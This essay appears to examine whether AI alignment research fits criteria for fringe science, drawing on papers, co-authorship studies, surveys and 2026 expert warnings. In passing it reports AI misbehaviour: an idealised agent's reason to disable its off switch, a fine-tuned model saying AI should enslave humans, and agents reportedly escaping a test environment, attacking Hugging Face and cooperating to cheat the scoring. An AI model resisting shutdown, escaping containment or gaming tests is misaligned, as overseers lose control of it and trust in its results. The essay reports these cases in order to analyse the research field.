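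Most of the replies conceded something. Several people called the field "pre-paradigmatic", Kuhn's term for a subject whose researchers don't yet share problems and methods, and one compared it to alchemy before chemistry. Another noted that many authors admit they have no reliable method, and argued that work can't be pseudoscience if it doesn't claim to be science. One critic distinguished the testable experiments from what he called "free floating" systems of ideas, with no tie to existing scientific theory and too little detail to test.

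One defender went much further, describing alignment as a crash programme to prevent a catastrophe and saying that it *should not* be scientific in Popper's sense. He argued that by the time anyone has data on how a superintelligent machine behaves, the field will no longer matter.

This is a reasonable argument for acting before the evidence is complete, as people do when they build flood defences, but it doesn't make the predictions more reliable. Engineers have records of past floods, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent machines. The argument changes what counts as evidence if someone uses it to excuse a prediction from scientific criticism, but not if they use it only to justify precautions. Both uses occur, so the mark is disputed for theory and for the catastrophe arguments.

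The technical papers from around 2015 are more conventional than this debate suggests. In *Corrigibility*, a workshop paper from that year, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. They used the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks the action with the highest expected score. If a machine expects to score 100 for finishing its task and 10 if someone presses the off button, it has a reason to disable the button. The designers could make the two outcomes equal by adding a bonus of 90 for being switched off, but the machine would then have no reason to keep the button working, or to put one on any machine it builds. The paper reports finding no design that solved every part of the problem.

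Future AI systems may not resemble this idealised agent. Economists constantly hear this kind of objection to their models. The paper's aim was plainly to extend an existing theory.

The experimental strand has been continuous with machine learning from the beginning. Its best-known early agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper discusses accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its reward function doesn't account for vases.

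Current experiments use ordinary methods to study stranger behaviour. In January 2026 *Nature* published work by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, who had trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on selected questions, while the original model never did. In one control, the researchers used the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security class. That model stayed normal, so the flawed code alone didn't explain the change.

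A commenter on Ngo's essay thought that the forums' ideas about personas had helped guide and explain this kind of research, though he wasn't sure. If he is right, an idea that another commenter calls unfalsifiable helped produce experiments that anyone with access to a model can repeat. An official who rejected the idea would still have had to consider the results.

### Who is manufacturing what?

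Norm violation is the most bitterly disputed characteristic, and people on several sides of the argument compare their opponents to the tobacco lobby.

The best-known attack on the field's motives comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist. In a 2024 paper, they grouped longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, with six other outlooks and called the group TESCREAL, after the initials. The others include transhumanism (the wish to enhance human beings through technology) and effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their case. Gebru and Torres studied the writings of leading figures, press investigations of funding, and histories of eugenics. They concluded that all seven outlooks descend from the eugenics movement,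 retain its discriminatory attitudes, and drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task.

Gebru and Torres also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. They want researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. They say talk of existential risk lets companies call themselves safety organisations while selling unsafe products. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, likewise criticises the use of safety language "to evade accountability".

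In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan replies that the label lumps together people who disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions outsiders may not notice, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future, just as Republicans and Democrats both assume that voters should choose their leaders. But someone can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because anyone who believes AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy.

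Brennan is right that the label groups people too loosely for an official to use. The history of an idea also has little to do with the criterion. An official who marked down an experiment because of the researchers' philosophy would herself break Merton's norm that a claim's source shouldn't matter. It would be different if she found that researchers dismissed evidence because of who produced it. The charge about accountability is more relevant, but it is mainly against companies.

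*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) develops that charge. Cigarette companies meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies act very differently, flooding the debate with possible future risks. Transformer describes a similar tactic as "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe, then say they must build the technology quickly before someone less careful does. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar, likewise finds opportunism behind much speculation about AI, and says this speculation also feeds academic studies of existential risk.

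The worry about superintelligent AI started outside the companies. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that it came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that scientists and philosophers such as Stephen Hawking and David Chalmers endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Companies may still exploit it now. But a former OpenAI researcher, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. That policy would be odd for a company that wants to spread alarm, though the account comes from only one source.

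Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned in 2018 that scepticism about superintelligence could also be manufactured. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicised scepticism, which has other aims, such as avoiding regulation. He found no equivalent of the tobacco industry's campaigns at that time. Most sceptics argued politely, often in academic journals, and one apologised for having published a comparison of Bostrom to Donald Trump.

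Baum saw hints of politicised scepticism. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field from another collapse in funding, and executives at Facebook and at Google's parent company had expressed doubts that also suited their business. He admitted that he could only guess at the executives' motives. He also cited a survey of 45 projects to build AGI, in which only two dismissed the risks.

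In *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention, the historian Naomi Oreskes discusses how industries have manufactured doubt about their harms and what this means for AI. A company could play down the harm its products do today and also talk up remote dangers, so this comparison with tobacco need not contradict Kayser-Bril's. An official who hears that AI companies behave like tobacco companies should therefore ask which claims the AI companies are supposed to have distorted. Nobody has produced evidence of fabricated research on AI catastrophe comparable to the tobacco industry's. Whether alignment research bears these marks of fringe science is disputed because companies have a motive to use the arguments about catastrophe, and some seem to do so.

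The disputed mark for experiments has a more ordinary basis, which is that many of the researchers work at AI companies that decide what they may publish. Another former employee described OpenAI's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look. If a company holds back unwelcome results, the published literature will mislead people even if every paper is honest.

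Critics also allege bias. A 2025 paper quoted in Transformer compares research on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, with 1970s research on ape language. The ape researchers saw more language in their animals' signs than was there. The critics fear that people who already expect dangerous AI will over-interpret a model's behaviour in the same way, especially as a small group with overlapping membership writes most of the papers. The critics take the risk seriously and want better experiments. Their complaint is mainly about the quality of the research, which the criteria weren't designed to measure.

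Theory has no mark for norm violation at either date, but an official assessing it between those dates might have given it one. For some years after 2018, MIRI kept most of its new research secret, partly because it feared that the results would help people build more powerful systems. Merton expected scientists to share their findings. Nuclear physicists have also kept results secret for safety, but doing so prevents other scientists from checking them.

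Nielsen argues that much alignment work, although well-intentioned, speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more obedient and also more useful, which helps companies sell it. None of the criteria covers a group with good aims whose work has harmful effects.

### Who is the audience?

Campaigning has an oblique orientation, since its audience is the public. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. There was less public campaigning in 2015. The main open letter that year asked for more research on making AI safe and beneficial, and leading AI researchers signed it, so its audience was at least partly scientific.

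Clearly meeting this criterion isn't a criticism, since an anti-smoking charity would meet it too. It would be more serious if campaigners asked the public to decide whether their scientific claims were correct, because that would suggest revolutionary intent, but they mostly cite scientists instead. A 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war was persuasive because its signatories included researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited in computer science.

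The catastrophe arguments have a mixed audience. *Superintelligence* was published by a university press and dealt with technical questions in philosophy, but it also became a bestseller. Forecasters write partly for governments. Many physicists also write for both specialists and the public, so it matters whether the specialists get a version they can criticise, and Bostrom's critics found much to discuss in his.

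Public attention can also affect how people see the theory and the experiments. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* attacks a film about AI for presenting Yudkowsky alongside Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist. It describes him as "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". He did write one, and Transformer reports that many of today's prominent alignment researchers say it influenced their decision to join the field. But a field can recruit people through fiction and still address its research to other researchers. An official who has only seen the film or read the book knows only the part of the field that least resembles science, and her opinion of either doesn't affect whether Betley's results are sound.

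## Is the alignment community socially separate from mainstream machine learning?

The alignment community seems to be partly separate, socially, from mainstream machine learning. Safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences, and the companies that build the leading models employ many alignment researchers. But the field also has its own forums, donors and training programmes. The most detailed evidence on who alignment researchers work with compares them with AI ethics researchers, so it is weaker evidence about their separation from machine learning as a whole.

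### Who writes papers with whom

AI ethics deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, mostly from systems already in use. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) collects 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure how much ethics and safety researchers collaborate. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems.

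Roytburg and Miller kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check that each one belonged. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 pure ethics, and anything in between mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way, left out anyone with a single paper, and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

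They found that 83.1 per cent of co-authorship ties were between researchers in the same group. The figures for each group are lower, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because a tie between the groups counts once in the total but against both groups. These percentages imply that of every 100 ties, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the ties would still have been within a group.

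These percentages seem to cover only two groups, yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network had mixed scores. The paper doesn't make clear whether Roytburg and Miller assigned them to one side or left them out. If they were left out, the 83 per cent figure excludes the people most likely to work across the divide.

They also looked at chains of co-authors. If Ann and Carol have each written with Bob, two steps connect Ann to Carol. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5 per cent lay on 88 per cent. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 53 per cent of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a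 few people having many co-authors, whichever field they are in.

Another of their results is better evidence of a gap. A chain of at most five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were shuffled.

None of this measures how far safety researchers are from machine learning as a whole. A safety researcher who never writes with an ethicist may write constantly with people who design models. Roytburg and Miller's "safety" group also contains a lot of ordinary machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) limited safety to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and compared its labels with theirs on papers that appear in both studies. Of 1,882 papers they had labelled as safety, only 27 per cent met the narrower definition. Another 31 per cent were about the reliability of models, 32 per cent were general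 machine learning, and the rest were ethics. So part of the gap that Roytburg and Miller found may be between ethicists and ordinary machine-learning researchers.

A direct answer would require a co-authorship network of all machine-learning papers and a count of how often alignment researchers write with other researchers. Silva's study comes closer to this than Roytburg and Miller's because it covers all the papers at the main conferences, but it records where papers appeared, not who co-wrote them.

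### Where the work appears

Silva had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The main aim was to learn whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and Silva found that it almost never does. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Of the safety papers, 97.1 per cent appeared at mainstream conferences on machine learning or language processing.

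That figure is weaker evidence of integration than it sounds, because those conferences published 97.5 per cent of all the papers in the sample, so safety papers were distributed like the rest. Silva also left out workshops, journals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), so we can't use the figure to estimate how much safety work never reaches a main conference.

Nearly three-quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training methods for alignment. Only 14 were mainly about scheming and deception, and two were about control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). Scheming, deception and control are among the most distinctive concerns of people who expect a catastrophe, but they hardly appear in the main programme of these conferences.

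Agent foundations, the theoretical work associated with MIRI, accounted for about six papers at the conferences in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent over that period because other safety work grew. Silva says, based on this fall in share, that agent foundations almost disappeared.

Much of the other alignment research appears outside mainstream machine learning venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the literatures of AI ethics and AI safety in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from two conferences. Safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started from an earlier collection and added papers from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. They note that the newest safety work often appears in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. An outsider therefore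 has to know whose work to look for.

Preprints are weak evidence of separation, because nearly everyone in machine learning uses them, and arXiv screens authors partly by their connections. The use of forums is stronger evidence. In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor who recalled that academics thought alignment "very fringe", wrote on LessWrong about why safety researchers outside universities didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. Transformer lists the reasons they usually gave him, which were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy and didn't want to. Speed also matters to them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

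These are reasons for not trying. Hess's parapsychologists, by contrast, said that journals and universities had turned them away.

Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with language processing conferences. But Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that academics in language processing were also taking up the subject, because students needed advisers and funders needed people to give grants to.

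### Money, training and jobs

Government agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism. The best known is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer reported that the funder had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the consequences of transformative AI, including universities. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

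The same circle of donors pays for much of the training. Programmes such as ARENA and MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors, prepare researchers for jobs in the field. A young researcher could therefore train, find work and publish without ever dealing with a university department or a public funder.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They describe a community held together by forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. As an example, they imagine a computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, and takes a job building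 language models in order to make them safer.

The community has also survived losing a major donor. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through the Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt later that year. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong".

People in the field also know one another well. METR, a non-profit that tests what the most advanced models can do, has hired people from leading AI companies and from organisations linked to effective altruism. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded. When Transformer published its article, Christiano headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled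 such conflicts of interest in good faith. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person".

However, many of these people work inside mainstream institutions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list of organisations that produce safety papers includes these:

- Companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.
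- Universities and academic institutes: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Mila in Montreal, and groups at Tsinghua University and University College London.
- Government: the UK AI Security Institute.
- Non-profits: METR, Redwood Research, FAR.AI and MIRI.

Although the list doesn't show how many people each one employs, a comparable list for parapsychology is hard to imagine. Some of Hess's parapsychologists hid their interest in psi until they had tenure, whereas the leading AI companies hire people specifically to work on alignment.

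Working for a company also distances researchers from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares company and university papers on generative AI published between 2020 and March 2025, and reports surprisingly little co-authorship between the two groups. Company papers also dominated the citations in research on safety and reliability. A university researcher who never writes with anyone in alignment may therefore just be seeing the split between industry and academia, which affects the rest of generative AI too. The cost of research widens that split. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Transformer, and no computer-science department can afford that many.

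### How much relevant work do outsiders do?

So far "the community" has meant people who identify with the field. Around 2020 an effective altruist tried to estimate how much work by people outside it was useful for alignment, and concluded that academics might contribute about as much as the community.

The estimate starts from the size of the two groups. Between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, while only 94 people had posted on the AI Alignment Forum since late 2018, about 37 of whom worked on alignment full time. Most academics did nothing relevant, so the model multiplies their number by this fraction:

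relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic work that makes AI more capable, and CS is the part of that work that also helps with short-term safety. S is the share of academic work directly about short-term safety, and SL is the part of short-term safety work that would also help align much more advanced systems. For example, a method that stops an image classifier from failing on blurry photographs improves its capability and its safety, and might or might not help align a superhuman machine.

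Suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80 per cent, S and CS are both 5 per cent, and SL is 10 per cent. The relevant share is then 0.9 per cent, or the equivalent of 810 full-time researchers. In the model, academics who aren't aiming at alignment are assumed to be 80 per cent less useful for it than people who are, which leaves the equivalent of 162 full-time researchers, more than four times the 37 on the forum.

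The result depends heavily on the discount. One commenter thought that work done without alignment in mind might be only 10 per cent less useful, but wouldn't have been surprised if it were 98 per cent less useful. At a 98 per cent discount, the 810 academics count as about 16 full-time researchers, fewer than half of the forum's 37. Another commenter thought the community did about 70 per cent of the valuable work, because alignment needs focused attention and people trying to do something else would rarely solve its central problems. The person who built the model was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers.

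The model's result also depends heavily on who counts as an outsider. Perhaps a third of the community's safety work took place at universities, and the model attributes all of that work to the community. Stanford's Center for AI Safety was working on many relevant topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence.

The separation is smaller under broader definitions of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition that counts any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety research, though they argue that safety researchers often talk in ways that conflict with it. Under this definition, the ethicists in Roytburg and Miller's network are safety researchers too, and the gap is a division within one field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps which terms occur together in the titles and abstracts of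 peer-reviewed safety papers. They cluster around familiar subjects such as robust classification and safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without doing damage along the way. The paper presents such research as a natural extension of the safety work that engineers have always done, a view on which most safety researchers have always been part of the mainstream.

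A narrower definition has the opposite effect. If alignment research means work on superhuman machines by people who post on the Alignment Forum, it will look separate almost automatically, because its members are defined by where they talk to each other. An official who hears a claim about whether alignment researchers are insular should ask which people the speaker has counted.

### Why might a field look separate?

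Even if a map of co-authors clearly showed separation, it might not distinguish between three possible explanations. A young specialism often has dense internal ties because few other people understand its problems. Collins's gravitational-wave physicists were firmly in the mainstream, yet they were close enough to give nearly identical reasons for ignoring Clapham. Scientists whom others exclude also collaborate mainly with each other. Members of a closed sect do the same because they avoid or distrust outsiders.

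Each explanation has some support in alignment. Safety papers at ordinary conferences have grown rapidly in number, as we would expect of a young specialism. Krueger and Saphra remember suspicion from academics, which suggests some exclusion, at least in the past. Transformer reports that some researchers live with, date and socialise online only with one another, which suggests a closed group, although academics commonly marry academics too. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that the community combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, but cancer researchers also have moral convictions about their work.

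The table gives some observations that would help to separate the explanations.

| What to measure | Young specialism | Excluded group | Closed sect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors from outside | More each year | Few, despite attempts to find them | Few, and little attempt to find them |
| Papers sent to mainstream conferences | Normal acceptance rate | Lower acceptance rate than similar work | Few submissions |
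| Citations | In both directions | Members cite outsiders, who don't cite them | Members mostly cite one another |
| Members who change their minds | They stay, or move to a neighbouring field | They struggle to find work outside | They lose friends, posts or funding |

Researchers could collect much of this evidence now. The ICLR conference, for instance, publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so someone could compare alignment papers with others of similar quality, though judging quality fairly would be difficult. An experiment would avoid that problem by sending different reviewers two versions of the same paper, one written in the vocabulary of alignment and the other in ordinary machine-learning terms. Lower scores for the alignment version would be good evidence of exclusion.

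Any such study also needs to compare the community with other fields. Roytburg and Miller's figure of 83 per cent would mean little if researchers in computer vision or cryptography kept to themselves just as much.

It would also help to know how alignment researchers treat criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an audit of alignment papers on topics including interpretability, red-teaming and robustness. The papers did best at openly stating their limitations, which we would not expect of a sect, but they rarely set out their uncertainty in a structured way. The same audit of other machine-learning papers would show whether alignment is unusual in either respect.

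Publications can't provide evidence on everything in the table. To learn what happens to members who change their minds, someone would have to spend time among alignment researchers, as Bartlett did on the fringe of physics. Some work of this kind has begun. According to an announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Ahmed and her colleagues were also studying how people in alignment go about their work.

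## Should mainstream machine learning classify alignment research this way?

Machine-learning researchers decide which papers to accept, which students to take on and which grants to support. They could use Collins's criteria to decide how seriously to take alignment research, and officials could then adopt their conclusion. But the criteria exist to help officials start from the mainstream consensus, so the first question is whether machine-learning researchers have one.

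### What AI researchers think about catastrophe

The newest large survey appears in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Since 2016, AI Impacts has polled people who publish at leading AI venues. It released this fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

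In answer to one question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because some researchers gave much higher figures. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. These figures include outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

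The researchers agreed more about safety research than about the pace of AI development. Seventy-two per cent wanted more or much more AI safety research, compared with 49 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one.

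*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 researchers with AI papers on arXiv. About 7.6 per cent started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3 per cent of respondents named existential risk. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which the team counted separately.

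The two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent may still worry most about misinformation, because she thinks it is already happening. The table compares the surveys on roughly matching concerns.

| Concern | AI Impacts: substantial or extreme concern | O’Donovan and colleagues: greatest worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 83% | 8.8% |
| Malicious use | 69–72% | 10.6% |
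| Inequality | 69–72% | 3.8% |
| Powerful AI with the wrong goals | 46% | 4.0% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 43% | 3.4% |

Researchers in both surveys worry more about misinformation and malicious use than about runaway AI. But over 40 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents were also seriously concerned about runaway AI, and a question that allows only one worry would miss most of that concern.

Critics say AI Impacts' survey questions invite alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part in the 2023 round because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain researchers are. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replies in AI Impacts'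 *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

If sceptics tend to decline the survey, as Dietterich did, the average will be too high. With a 10 per cent response rate, AI Impacts can be sure only that about 760 of the nearly 20,000 people it wrote to put the risk at 10 per cent or more. The average could also be too low. AI Impacts thinks it reached too few people at the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at these venues.

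Both surveys also date from 2024. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. The sample is too small to show how opinion has changed.

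An official has no agreed probability of catastrophe to start from. A large majority of researchers favor more safety research, although that includes much besides alignment. There is no sign that the mainstream considers the question of catastrophe settled.

### What researchers said in 2026

Several researchers at the leading companies expressed much stronger views in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies were gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes colleagues who supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, though he considered the risk from current models low. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers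 believed they were building something that could kill everyone.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These figures can't be averaged or ranked because they cover different periods or depend on different conditions.

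Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Paul Christiano gave no number, but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

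Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the interviewees aren't representative, because it recruited them through its own contacts and safety staff were overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

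A larger group of more than 1,250 researchers made a more cautious request in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that the world may need to buy time and lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. Someone could sign this letter without thinking extinction likely. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories' employers.

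Other people thought the alarm was doing harm. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by promoting a "doomer narrative". In March O'Donovan and colleagues, all social scientists, urged policy-makers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. They think most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

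O'Donovan and colleagues also argue that the people closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it. The September statements partly fit this, since the estimates vary enormously and Hinton says nobody knows how to make them. But some of the most worried people work on the most advanced models, so an official can't assume the alarm comes from outsiders who don't understand the technology.

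### Is this a live scientific controversy?

Weinel's four tests for a counterfeit controversy can show whether the dispute is really scientific, but they must be applied to a definite claim. A moderate one is that AI systems built with roughly today's methods could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, and that the chance of this is high enough to justify precautions.

**Conceptual continuity.** People who make this claim mostly want to keep existing machine learning and ask where it leads. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, discuss a possibility Good described in 1965, that machines could design ever better machines. Their co-authors include Hinton, the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Some alignment theorists would like to replace mainstream concepts, but the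 claim doesn't depend on the concepts they propose.

**Expertise.** Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, easily pass this test on the technical part of the claim. It is harder to say who has expertise on whether a superhuman system could defeat governments and armies, because nobody, including the sceptics, has experience of one.

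**Constitutive work.** Evidence supports parts of the claim. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on flawed code could make it hostile in other ways. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them so that they could cheat.

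These studies show that agents can escape and cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, but not that they would try to take over the world or could succeed. Anyone who cited them as proof that extinction is 70 per cent likely within three years would be claiming more than the research supports, as Wakefield did about the MMR vaccine. The moderate claim has enough research behind it that it shouldn't be classified as fringe.

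**Explicit argument.** Specialists are still arguing. Published papers can give a false impression that a dispute is still active, as they did in Joseph Weber's case. Surveys help because they also reach researchers who have never published on the subject, and these researchers disagree widely.

Weinel's test is whether specialists are still arguing about a claim, not whether it is their main concern. The finding that only 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry is therefore weak support for the objection that a few loud voices are keeping the controversy going. Some specialists also disagree about whether artificial general intelligence is coming. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 per cent of researchers who thought it inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. The second group was much more likely to worry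 about hype.

The moderate claim is therefore part of an ongoing scientific controversy. Officials misrepresent that controversy if they say that scientists have shown AI will probably kill everyone, or that scientists have dismissed the idea.

### The case for classifying

Even in a live controversy, conferences have too few reviewers and officials have too little time to examine every claim. A classification could at least help them decide which alignment work to read first. It would save less public money than a classification of physics might, because private donors fund much of alignment research. But universities still have to decide how many posts and doctoral places to give alignment research.

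Defenders can also argue that officials will sort the claims whether or not anyone gives them criteria. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and halt other advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. A member of Congress can't vote on this bill without deciding whose warnings to believe. A poll found that 68 per cent of likely voters were in favour, but public support doesn't establish whether the danger is real.

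If machine learning researchers have to sort alignment claims anyway, explicit criteria seem better than private impressions. An alignment researcher can't do much about a rumour that his field is a cult, but if a committee said that the field rejected outside criticism, he could show it papers that had changed in response to critics.

Opponents of classification can answer that explicit criteria may look more objective than they are. In the previous sections' scoring of the four strands of alignment research at two dates, only one mark clearly applied and 15 were disputed. Two careful committees could therefore reach opposite verdicts while both appearing to have followed a procedure. Defenders of classification could ask each committee to publish its reasons and the disputed marks, which would help if people read more than the verdict.

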